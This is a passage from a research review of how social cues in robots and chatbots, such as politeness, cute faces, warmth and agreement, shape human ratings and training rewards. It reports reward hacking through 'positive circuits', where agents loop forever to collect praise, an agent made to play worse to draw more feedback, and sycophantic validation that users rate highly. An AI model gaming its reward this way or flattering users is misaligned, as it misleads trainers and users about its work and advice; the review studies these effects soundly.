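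In the kitchen experiment, by contrast, nobody chose BERT B, which made a mistake without apologising. People also trusted it significantly less than the version that made no mistake, and were no more satisfied with it. The type of mistake may explain why the results differ. A robot that points the wrong way can seem cheeky, whereas one that drops an egg has spoiled what its partner was waiting for. But this is only a guess, because the experiments used different robots, tasks and questions.

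### Politeness and face

Apologising is a form of politeness, and the most influential theory of politeness explains why it might work. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the positive self-image that people maintain in front of others. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later distinguished positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens positive face, and orders threaten negative face. People soften these threats by being polite, for example by saying "Could I get past?" instead of "Move". BERT C's question about the job put people in an awkward position because an honest "no" would have threatened the robot's face, as if the robot had a self-image to maintain.

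*Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* used the linguist Robin Lakoff's three rules of politeness: don't impose, give options and be friendly. It chose them over a theory based on protecting face partly because protecting face relies heavily on words and varies between cultures, whereas even a robot arm that cannot speak can follow Lakoff's rules. In eight experiments with a total of 203 people, an arm or a small wheeled robot fetched things to set a table and communicated through text on a screen. Each person saw one version that followed none of the rules, one that followed only "don't impose" and one that followed all three.

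Enjoyment and satisfaction rose with each level of politeness. Trust was higher when the robot followed one politeness rule than when it followed none, but did not rise significantly further when it followed all three. About 76% of young adults preferred the politest robot, compared with 49% of older adults. Another 27% of older adults preferred the robot that followed no rules.

However, the polite robots also gave better service. The least polite version set the table for a dairy meal without asking. The other two let people choose between dairy and meat and change the plates afterwards, so someone who wanted meat had a practical reason to be more satisfied. Comparing these two versions is a fairer test of manner because both offered that choice. The politest version added a greeting, thanks and a few more options. It increased enjoyment and satisfaction but did not significantly increase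 trust. The experiments did not measure how competent the robots seemed.

### A polite waiter and a rude one

Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) asked about competence in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*. At a Swedish university, 24 students each sat at a table while the robot Pepper, controlled by a hidden operator, played a waiter. An experimenter played another customer, who was either polite or rude to the robot. The robot was also either polite or rude, and every student watched all four combinations.

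The polite robot averaged 4.27 out of 5 for competence and the rude one 2.57. The customer's manners made a difference too:

| Competence rating (1–5) | Polite customer | Rude customer |
|---|---|---|
| Polite robot | 4.50 | 4.05 |
| Rude robot | 2.32 | 2.82 |

In every scene the robot took the order, crossed the room and returned with dummy refreshments, so the delivery was the same, but other parts of the service differed. When the polite customer asked how long the order would take, the rude robot refused to give a useful answer ("It takes as long as it takes"). It also told one customer to leave after finishing. The students could reasonably rate a waiter as less competent for withholding information and driving customers away. Each scene also involved a different item, such as tea or cheesecake, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

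The rude robot's higher rating with a rude customer is harder to explain by the quality of its service. Students found its behaviour more justifiable when the customer had provoked it, and that sympathy may have raised their opinion of its competence through a halo effect. But the robot's lines also differed between the scenes, and its insults to the rude customer were, if anything, harsher.

Kaptelinin and colleagues did not include a neutral robot, so the results don't show whether politeness raised the ratings or rudeness lowered them. If the difference came mostly from rudeness, training an already civil robot to be more polite would do little to raise its ratings. Some students found the polite robots too polite.

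*Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* describes another experiment, in which a robot receptionist gave directions. Its politeness improved people's impressions of it but did not affect performance. In a 2021 study by Rea and Schneider, people did not prefer a rude robot exercise trainer, but they performed better with it, probably because it challenged them. If that trainer had learned from its users' approval, it might have become more pleasant and less effective.

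## How people reward a robot they are training

Most of the robot experiments described so far measured opinions, such as how likeable or competent a robot seemed. A robot in training learns instead from the points or button presses that people give while watching it act. Fewer experiments have recorded this feedback, but they come closest to measuring human reward. They also show that people tend to reward generously even when the machine has no friendly face.

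### More praise than punishment

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes an experiment in which 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could teach Sophie only by using a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and their pay depended on how well Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

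On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. A robot that improves deserves more praise over time, so Thomaz and colleagues also looked at the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Most people were already giving more positive rewards than negative. Human trainers' tendency to reward more than they punish, even for poor behaviour, is called positive feedback bias.

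Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people rewarded the robot, Sophie, more than they punished it. People may treat the robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and feel bad about punishing it. Several participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have felt ignored and stopped punishing Sophie, because it did not visibly react to punishment and its learning algorithm changed its behaviour only gradually.

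These explanations have different consequences for robot design. If people use praise to encourage the robot, they should praise a robot that seems to have feelings even more. If they stop punishing because nothing happens, they should punish a robot more when it reacts at once. Thomaz and colleagues planned to test the second idea by having Sophie undo its last action after a negative reward, such as by putting down an object it had just picked up.

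Participants also used some rewards to suggest what the robot should do next. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. These rewards make sense only as hints to use the object next, but the algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what had already happened. A trainer who gives many such hints will look more lenient than one who doesn't.

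The bias has appeared in other tasks. For *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers trained agents that could not clear ten lines a game, yet they too gave mostly positive reward.

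Trainers were stricter in a new experiment in the same paper, where only two-thirds of the 42 gave mostly positive reward. Many of them were training agents that responded badly to praise because of how the agents valued the future.

### Positive circuits

Unlike TAMER, most reinforcement learning methods add up future rewards, and a number called the discount factor, $\gamma$, sets how much the later ones count:

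$$\text{total} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the next reward, $r_1$ the one after it, and so on. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts. When $\gamma$ is 1, a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now.

Suppose a kind trainer gives +1 for every step, and the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking in circles forever is worth

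$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

and reaching the goal in ten steps is worth

$$\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99} \approx 9.6$$

An agent can earn far more reward by never reaching its goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is any repeatable loop that earns the agent more reward than punishment each time. Occasional punishment doesn't solve the problem, since a loop with two rewards of +1 for every −1 still earns about a third as much as one with no punishment.

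The trainer could try to make the reward for the final step large enough to outweigh the rewards from the loop. The table shows how large it would have to be.

| Discount factor | Looping forever | Goal in ten steps, at +1 a step | Final reward needed to make finishing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | More than 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.8 | More than 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | More than 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 | More than 100 |
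| 1 | Infinite | 10 | No finite reward is enough |

This makes a social cue more dangerous than it would be for a TAMER agent. Suppose a trainer gives an average of −0.1 for each step that doesn't finish the task and +1 for the step that does. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth −10 and reaching the goal in ten steps is worth about 0.05, so the agent heads for the goal. If a friendly face leads the trainer to add 0.2 to every reward, wandering is worth +10 and reaching the goal only about 2. The agent now does better by never finishing, even though the trainer still ranks the steps in the same order.

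Knox and Stone tested the problem with reward models fitted to 19 people's feedback on the hill-climbing car. With a discount factor of 1, the agent performed as badly as possible under all 19 models, and with 0.99, it did so under 18. Yet under every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward with a discount factor of 1 than with 0. All five agents that the researchers watched drove in loops.

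Those 19 people had trained short-sighted agents, however, and might have given different rewards to far-sighted ones. The experiment with 42 trainers therefore kept each agent's discount factor the same in training and in the test. Each trainer guided a simulated robot through a small maze. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was significant ($p$ = 0.0006). Some trainers adapted, including one whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 and who said that only the punishment key had any effect. But 35 of the 42 reward models still contained a positive circuit, including half of those from people who mostly punished.

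Ignoring future reward, as TAMER does, avoids the problem, but the trainer has to judge every step and the agent can't discover a better route than the one the trainer has in mind. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, instead sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let it go on collecting reward. If the task never ends, a constant bonus adds the same amount to every plan, so the agent no longer loses reward by reaching the goal. Far-sighted agents then learned well in a simple maze. Agents that mostly updated their estimates for nearby situations, as many algorithms for larger tasks do, still performed worse, apparently because people's rewards were so positive.

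*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) questions whether an agent should add up human reward. In its experiments, people's feedback depended on what the learner was already doing. For example, a trainer might praise a clumsy first attempt but later give no praise for the same movement because the robot could do better. The paper's algorithm, COACH, is designed to learn from this feedback instead of treating it as a fixed score. This should weaken positive circuits, in which a robot repeats a loop of actions to collect praise. It would not remove the effect of a friendly face, because if the face leads a trainer to praise an action they would otherwise have punished, the praise still strengthens that action.

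### Do appealing robots receive more praise?

Sophie's trainers all saw the same robot, so we can't tell from their generosity whether appearance matters. Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) varied the partner in *The carrot and the stick*. Twelve people played a game with a partner, naming or counting objects in pictures. They could give the partner plus points for a correct answer and minus points for a mistake. The researchers told them they were playing with a human, a computer and three robots in turn: a realistic android, a more machine-like humanoid and the robot dog AIBO. Every partner had the same two error rates, 20% and 40%.

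According to the abstract, people praised the most human-like and animal-like robots more and punished them less, but the overall differences between partners were not significant for how strongly people praised ($p$ = 0.096) or how often they punished ($p$ = 0.090). Some pairs of partners did differ, such as AIBO and the computer, which people punished more often than AIBO when errors were rare. But none of the reported $p$-values would remain significant after a full correction for comparing five partners. Hardly any participants believed they were playing with a robot. In a second study, people praised AIBO more than they praised a human partner but punished it just as much.

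Eggers and colleagues tested appearance more directly in their 2025 pilot by changing only a robot's eyes. The 14 participants rated the large-eyed face significantly cuter than the small-eyed control (4.0 against 2.79 out of 5). For each face, they watched recordings of the robot trying to place a soft toy four times, two successful and two not, and could press the positive or negative key as often as they liked.

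| | Cute face | Control face |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presses for each negative press, on average | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| Standard deviation | 2.26 | 1.23 |

Participants favoured both robots, but favoured the cuter one more. The difference had a one-tailed $p$ of 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-tailed test, which allows for the possibility that people are stricter with cute robots, would give about 0.12. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published test statistic, is roughly −0.3 to 2.2, so the true effect could be large, absent or slightly negative. The paper's conclusion that cuteness has "a statistical impact" on feedback is too strong.

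The ratio of positive to negative presses also exaggerates the influence of very generous people. Someone who gives six positive presses and three negative ones has a ratio of 2. If two of the negative presses become positive, the ratio rises to 8. A few participants with ratios this high could account for much of the difference between the averages.

Eggers and colleagues also do not report whether each participant saw the same movements with both faces. They recorded twelve attempts and gave each participant a random sample of four. Using the same sample for both faces would have matched the two sessions, although people would have judged each movement twice. If the samples differed, some people may have seen better attempts with one face than with the other. The attempts could differ noticeably in quality because the label "success" covered near misses as well as completed placements.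 Random sampling would not favour either face on average, but with 14 people it could easily do so by chance.

Other features of the pilot make it hard to interpret:

- People gave the first robot they saw a higher overall rating than the second, whichever face it had.
- The gripper broke on the second day and worked again only for the last three participants. The ratio followed a similar pattern with and without it.
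- Several people found the control face's "blank stare" unsettling. An unpleasant control could produce the same gap as an appealing cute face, and there was no version without a face.
- The reported ratio combines successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether people praised the cute robot more for failing, which is the error that would do most harm in training.

The researchers told participants that their feedback was for later processing, so nobody thought they were training the robot live. This weakness may matter less than it seems. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) compared 27 people who knew they were teaching a Tetris agent with 30 who believed they were only criticising a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often and produced agents of similar skill. On both measures, the data favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four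 to one. However, that agent had no face, and people might feel more responsible for a cute robot that they believed they were teaching.

### A proposed fix: stochastic TAMER

Eggers and colleagues also changed TAMER to account for overgenerous trainers. Their version, stochastic TAMER, keeps a score for each trainer and lowers it when the trainer praises an action that is poor according to the task's own reward. If the score falls below a threshold, the algorithm starts turning praise into punishment with probability $p$, which rises if the score stays low.

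The earlier example of a robot placing a toy, in which a friendly face turned the average reward for short drops positive, shows what this does. If a fraction $q$ of the trainer's presses are positive, the average after random flipping is

$$q(1-2p) - (1-q)$$

| Share of praise flipped | Correct placement | Short drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.90 | +0.10 |
| 20% | +0.52 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.05 | −0.45 |

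Flipping a fifth of the praise makes the reward for the short drop negative again, so the robot will keep trying other actions. Flipping half makes the reward negative even for the correct placement. The algorithm flips deserved and undeserved praise alike, so the gap in reward between good and bad actions also narrows, from 0.8 to 0.64 with a fifth flipped and to 0.4 with half.

Eggers and colleagues tried the method in Wumpus World, a simple grid game with holes, a monster and a treasure. They set the feedback at three levels of positivity. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18, while the stochastic version did better but stayed below zero for all ten rounds. When half of the feedback was positive, the stochastic version reached a positive score by the sixth round. With ideal feedback, the two versions performed identically. None of these tests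 involved a robot's face or the 14 participants' feedback.

Stochastic TAMER's main weakness is that it judges the trainer by a reward from the task itself, which many real tasks lack. If such a reward exists, the agent could learn from it directly or combine it with the trainer's feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests a less demanding approach. It would estimate people's bias by comparing their feedback with correct answers for a small reference set, then apply that estimate to new feedback.

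### Cues that change when people give feedback

A social cue can also affect training without making people give higher rewards. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020), 23 people taught the humanoid robot iCub to point at balls in a particular order, using a joystick to give continuous feedback between −100 and +100. In one session, iCub only pointed. In the other, it looked at the ball before pointing and showed on its face how well learning was going. When uncertain, it also moved its hand in mid-air before looking at a ball.

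When iCub only pointed, people began giving feedback on average about halfway through the movement. When it looked first, they began during the look, before the arm had started to point, so they were judging what the robot was about to do.

This could help or harm learning, depending on how the software assigns the feedback. A system like Nexi's credits each press to what the robot has just done. If a trainer reacts to a glance, the system could reward or punish the glance, or whatever came before it, instead of the choice of ball. Software that linked the feedback to the robot's intended action could avoid this error and even stop the robot before it made a mistake.

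People also gave negative feedback while iCub hesitated, strongly when it went on to choose the wrong ball and slightly even when it chose correctly. Matarese and Sciutti think people had noticed that the robot needed help. A robot that treated this feedback as a penalty for hesitating would learn not to show its uncertainty, which would make it harder to teach.

The more expressive robot also scored higher for likeability and human-likeness. But gaze, facial expression and hesitation changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one. Matarese and Sciutti attribute the earlier feedback to gaze because it began at that moment. They did not compare how well iCub learned in the two sessions.

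### Cues that make people better teachers

A robot's glance can also show a teacher what the robot has learned incorrectly. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a robot by demonstration, sorting objects into three bins by a rule that the robot had to work out. Before each object reached its bin, the robot indicated where it predicted the object would go.

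They first tested the idea online, where 87 people taught a virtual character that moved towards its best guess. The results depended on what the learner started out believing:

- When it was strongly inclined to put everything in the nearest bin, showing its guesses helped people choose better examples, and it learned more.
- When it had no preference at the start, its final performance was about the same with or without the guesses.
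- When it could not take shape into account, which the rule required, its performance was lower with the guesses. People gave more examples before they realised that it could not learn the rule, though they ended up with a more accurate idea of what it knew.

Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach a PR2 robot that started with the same inclination towards the nearest bin and showed its guesses only by turning its head. Nine students realised what the head movements meant, and the robot learned more from them when it used those movements. The others thought the robot was nodding or watching where an object had come from, and their teaching did not improve.

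Everyone taught the robot without gaze first, so practice could explain some of the gain. But the students who misread the gaze had the same practice and showed no such gain, which suggests that understanding the cue mattered. The finding is tentative because only 17 people took part. Demonstrations also differ from rewards, but Huang and colleagues describe earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal that found a similar effect with rewards. In that work, people gave a learning agent more informative rewards when it used gaze to show what it was about to do, and the agent learned faster.

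There is less evidence that a robot's displays of emotion change how people reward it. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, had 61 people teach three colours to the small humanoid NAO. The robot either showed no emotions, showed joy, distress, hope and fear based on its learning, or showed these emotions and also explained its hopes and fears. Neither people's teaching nor the robot's learning differed significantly between the versions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only difference in people's impressions was that the emotional robot seemed more novel than the unemotional one.

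This null result concerns how people taught, and leaves open whether a robot's emotions make people more generous with rewards. People told NAO whether it had shown the right colour, but the software had fixed the reward in advance to match the correct answer, so sympathy for a distressed robot could not have changed what it learned. The task was also so simple that the robot's emotions could reveal little to the people teaching it.

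Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*. Their participants demonstrated dances to a robot, saw an accuracy score and chose whether to repeat each dance. However, the scores did not depend on what participants did, so better teaching did not produce better learning.

### Cues that change how much feedback people give

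More feedback gives a system more examples to learn from, but not necessarily useful ones. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues asked 51 people to train a Tetris agent over a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart of either the agent's uncertainty about its moves or the number of lines it had cleared in each game.

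| What trainers saw | Amount of feedback, compared with the game alone | Lines the trained agent cleared per game |
|---|---|---|
| Game alone | – | 927 |
| Game and performance | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty | 390% more | 645 |

The people who saw the agent's uncertainty gave nearly five times as much feedback as those who saw only the game, yet their agents scored lowest. The differences in feedback were statistically significant but the differences in lines cleared were not, so the experiment does not establish that showing uncertainty made the agents worse. Still, people can give an agent much more feedback without clearly improving its performance.

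How the software measured uncertainty may explain the pattern. It compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback, so any feedback on an unfamiliar board lowered the uncertainty bar, whether or not it was right. Li and colleagues suspect that people began trying to shrink the bar instead of improving the agent's play. In the later stages, these trainers gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including some that were probably of little use for learning.

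A robot's confused expression could create an incentive similar to the bar chart's, although the chart is not a social cue. If a robot looks puzzled until someone presses a button, people may press one to relieve its apparent confusion. The robot would then collect plenty of feedback, but people would give some of it without thinking much about the task.

Another experiment in the 2012 paper by Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could get more feedback by behaving badly. A Tetris agent made worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this did not significantly increase the amount of feedback. Among those who had trained a competent agent, feedback appeared to increase, but the increase was only marginally significant. Overall, the misbehaving agents learned significantly less than agents that always chose the move they predicted the trainer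 would reward most. The bad moves may have produced less useful examples, or frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse.

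## Tone, voice and human-like language in conversational agents

A text chatbot's social cues are all in its wording. Studies of which replies people prefer come closer to measuring human reward than most of the robot experiments do, because developers train chatbots on the same kinds of judgment. But as with Lambert's blunt and warm replies, a change of tone often changes the content too. Agreeing rather than disagreeing with the user changes a reply's conclusion, and replacing hedges with confident wording strengthens its claims.

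### What people reward in a reply

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. Participants had first said in a survey how important they found qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then wrote to chatbots and rated, from 1 to 100, up to four models' replies to each opening message. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each reply. Seven stood in for qualities in the survey. The other five, which the survey did not cover, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, validation phrases such as "great question", and refusals or disclaimers.

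The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features. The estimates compare replies to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each reply and where the reply appeared on the screen.

| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
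| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

The five features missing from the survey explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven stand-ins did. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings of replies to the same message. Adding the stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five features instead raised it to 23.1%. The stand-ins were also crude. The one for factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words.

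This is weak evidence about social cues, because Chen and colleagues do not single out the two more social features, sentiment and validation. Validation phrases also had no significant association with the reasons people gave for their choices. Longer replies may also contain more useful information. In later turns, where people rated two replies from the same model, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with only 1.84 more points.

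People also tended to judge the reply they preferred as more factual and informative when it was longer than the alternatives. The association was small (0.09, where 1 would be perfect), and nobody checked whether the longer replies really were more accurate.

People's stated priorities did not clearly predict how much weight they gave to proxies for those priorities. Still, people who said they valued a quality tended to favour models that other participants had judged strong on it. For length, concrete requests were a better guide than stated priorities, as participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less.

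### Warmth and courtesy

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* provides the clearest evidence that wording can raise ratings, because its rewritten replies kept the original conclusions. Rewriting comments written by humans raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.67). Participants also compared the two versions on a scale from −2 (definitely prefer the original) to +2 (definitely prefer the rewrite). The average was about +1, both for which reply people would be more likely to listen to and for which they would want as personal advice.

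Rewriting replies that language models had written had a smaller effect. Those replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human comments, so there may have been less to gain. The same doubt applies to the experiment with the rude robot waiter.

One of the three experiments in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of tone in AI replies. Of the paper's 2,405 participants, 804 took part in this experiment. They imagined being in a dispute and read one reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant overall effect on rated quality, trust or willingness to use the assistant again.

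Two differences between the experiments might explain their different results. Receptive wording engages with the person's own point of view, while the warm style added emotion, informality and personal connection. Participants in the receptiveness experiment also compared two versions, which makes differences in wording easier to notice. Preference training usually relies on comparisons too, so a tone that hardly affects the rating of a reply judged alone could still decide which of two replies people prefer.

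*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found almost no link between courtesy and being chosen in HH-RLHF, an ordinary preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two replies. The correlation with being chosen was −0.007 for politeness markers and 0.017 for positive sentiment. Chosen replies were about 0.01 standard deviations less polite and 0.03 standard deviations more positive than rejected ones.

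This null result comes from real preference votes, but nobody held the content of the replies fixed. If people liked courteous wording but models also used it to soften unhelpful answers, the two effects could cancel out. Counting phrases is also a rough way to measure manner. The same analysis flagged about 72% of both chosen and rejected replies as refusals, which seems too high. The result makes a strong, general preference for polite wording unlikely in this dataset, but it does not show whether courtesy would help when two replies are otherwise the same.

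*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which training models to sound warmer made them less accurate.

### Agreement and praise

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, mainly to test what happens when an AI system takes the user's side. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either validated or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a validating or a critical chatbot.

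The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, when the reply or chatbot was validating.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
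| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the first two experiments, people gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict and had more trust in its source's capability. If the verdict was correct, they rated worse advice more highly. But the forum's verdict reflects one community's norms, and the live chat had no independent verdict. Some participants in the live chat may have been in the right, and a chatbot that validated them would have deserved its higher rating.

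Agreement changes a reply's content, so the experiments did not hold content fixed. They also included no neutral reply, so they can't show whether validation raised ratings or disapproval lowered them. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which would make it hard to write a reply that people see as neutral.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the validating and critical assistants as equally objective, suggesting that they did not notice the validating assistants' bias. One reason may be that users are seldom told outright that they are "right". When someone asked about pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, a model's reply was that the behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

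This may help reconcile these results with PRISM, where validation phrases had no clear role. A phrase count can detect "great question", but not a carefully worded excuse for lying to a partner. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish counting phrases, which measures surface language, from detecting sycophancy, which requires checking what the model endorsed. They also describe research by Sharma and colleagues in which replies that matched a user's stated view often received higher preference ratings. The evidence that people reward agreement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reward stock praise.

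### Confident wording

A confident answer is more useful than a hedged one if it is correct, but more harmful if it is wrong. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), which Chen and colleagues cite as earlier work on assertive responses, found that assertiveness affects how accurate raters think a response is. This is distinct from liking, because a rater who dislikes a chatbot's manner might still believe what it says.

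Later work by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), *HumT DumT*, offers indirect support. They scored replies for social status by whether a language model gave the text a higher probability after verbs such as "commanded" and "demanded" than after "pleaded" and "asked". In five preference datasets, the replies people preferred scored higher on status. A high score is only a rough sign of confident wording, and the preferred replies may have been better in other ways.

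An experimenter could separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy by writing both correct and incorrect answers in a confident and a hedged version. Raters would judge how likely each answer is to be true without looking it up. Suppose confident wording raises that judgment from 60% to 75% for correct answers and from 50% to 65% for incorrect ones. Both increase by 15 percentage points, so raters would believe confident answers more without getting better at spotting errors.

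### First-person feelings and apologies

*HumT DumT* is mainly about whether people prefer chatbots that sound human. Its measure compares how likely a language model finds a text $s$ after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it finds the same text after "It said":

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

The score is high for "Hello!" and low for computer code. Pronouns, especially "I", are among the features most closely associated with a high score. In chatbot replies, the score rises with warmth ($r$ = 0.45) and social closeness ($r$ = 0.87) and falls with status ($r$ = −0.80).

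People preferred the less human-like replies in all five datasets, but the differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like on this measure. Greetings were the exception within PRISM, with preferred replies about 3% more human-like. Users may well prefer a warm reply when they say hello, but the difference for greetings was not statistically significant, and the greetings varied in more than warmth.

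Like the politeness analysis, this one used preference votes without holding the content fixed. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the competing replies often come from different models, and the more human-like one is plainly worse. When a user asked "how old are you?", one model claimed to be 30, while the preferred reply came from a model that explained it was an AI. Another human-like reply opened with "No problem, I can help you with that!" and lost to one that began with the answer. People could have been rejecting the falsehood and padding rather than the human-like tone.

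Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Three people chose between the two replies to each prompt, and the majority decided the winner. The less human-like model won 40% of the time and the original 36%, which was not a significant difference. If the remaining prompts had no winner, the less human-like model won about 53% of the decided prompts (95% confidence interval roughly 48% to 58%), so a strong preference in either direction is unlikely.

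Even this slight lead may not be due to tone alone. The researchers trained the new model on replies that people had preferred, which may have improved it in other ways too. They also trained a comparison model on preferred replies without regard to tone, but they did not have people compare the two models.

Participants' comments suggest that tastes differ. Some liked the original model for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", because an AI does not feel things, and another objected to AI that pretends to care. The less human-like replies also left out pleasantries and follow-up questions, and participants praised them for getting to the point.

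People may also dislike frequent reminders that they are talking to a machine. In the PRISM reanalysis, the feature associated with lower ratings included phrases such as "as an AI" and "I am sorry, but", as well as statements that the model has no feelings or opinions. These phrases usually accompany a refusal, so the lower ratings may reflect the lack of help rather than the apology or disclaimer.

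A chatbot's apology for refusing a request also differs from a robot's apology for dropping an egg. The refusal phrases in PRISM therefore cannot show whether a chatbot benefits from apologising for a mistake. Testing that would require comparing identical chatbot errors with and without an apology, as was done with robots.

### Calling it human, or describing it as human

People rate a reply more highly when they believe a person wrote it. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. An AI had written all the replies, and the wording was identical under both labels. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points out of seven, trust in the source's capability by 0.56 and trust in its integrity by 1.09.

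Only the label differed in this comparison, so the label caused the difference in rated quality, which was as large as the increase from validation in the first experiment. Yet the label did not significantly change how much the reply influenced people's view of the dispute. People can therefore rate an AI reply lower and still be swayed by it just as much.

Describing an AI system in human terms has much less effect than claiming that a human wrote the reply. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 people answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that had the same substance but were worded differently. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred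 to the mechanisms behind them.

The study measured 13 outcomes, such as who people think is responsible for AI's harms and whether they think AI will replace human experts. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The test could detect a change of opinion, because a separate group who read articles about AI's dangers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably.

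Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI in general, not ratings of an AI system's answers. The human-like wording also came from a journalist or company describing the system, and a chatbot talking about its own feelings might have a different effect. Still, the result agrees with the robot meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which a human name or backstory alone did not improve outcomes.

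### Voices, faces and bodies

A more natural voice can make an agent more likeable without making it seem more capable. In *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), 800 people watched a three-minute video in which an assistant called Otto successfully helped someone plan a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices: basic computer speech, a newer AI-generated voice, a real human voice, or a human voice edited to sound robotic. The script was always the same.

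In the main analysis, which left out the edited voice, the results were as follows.

| Rating | Did the voice matter? | Did the body matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Yes | Yes |
| Likeability | Yes | No |
| Perceived intelligence | No | No |
| Trust | No | No |

People liked the AI-generated and human voices about equally, and both more than basic computer speech. The body made less difference than the voice. People rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the humanoid robot, which fits poorly with Lombard and Xu's view that a human shape is among the strongest cues. The robot's only visible expression was the changing light in its eyes and mouth, so it may have seemed stiff compared with a human-sounding voice.

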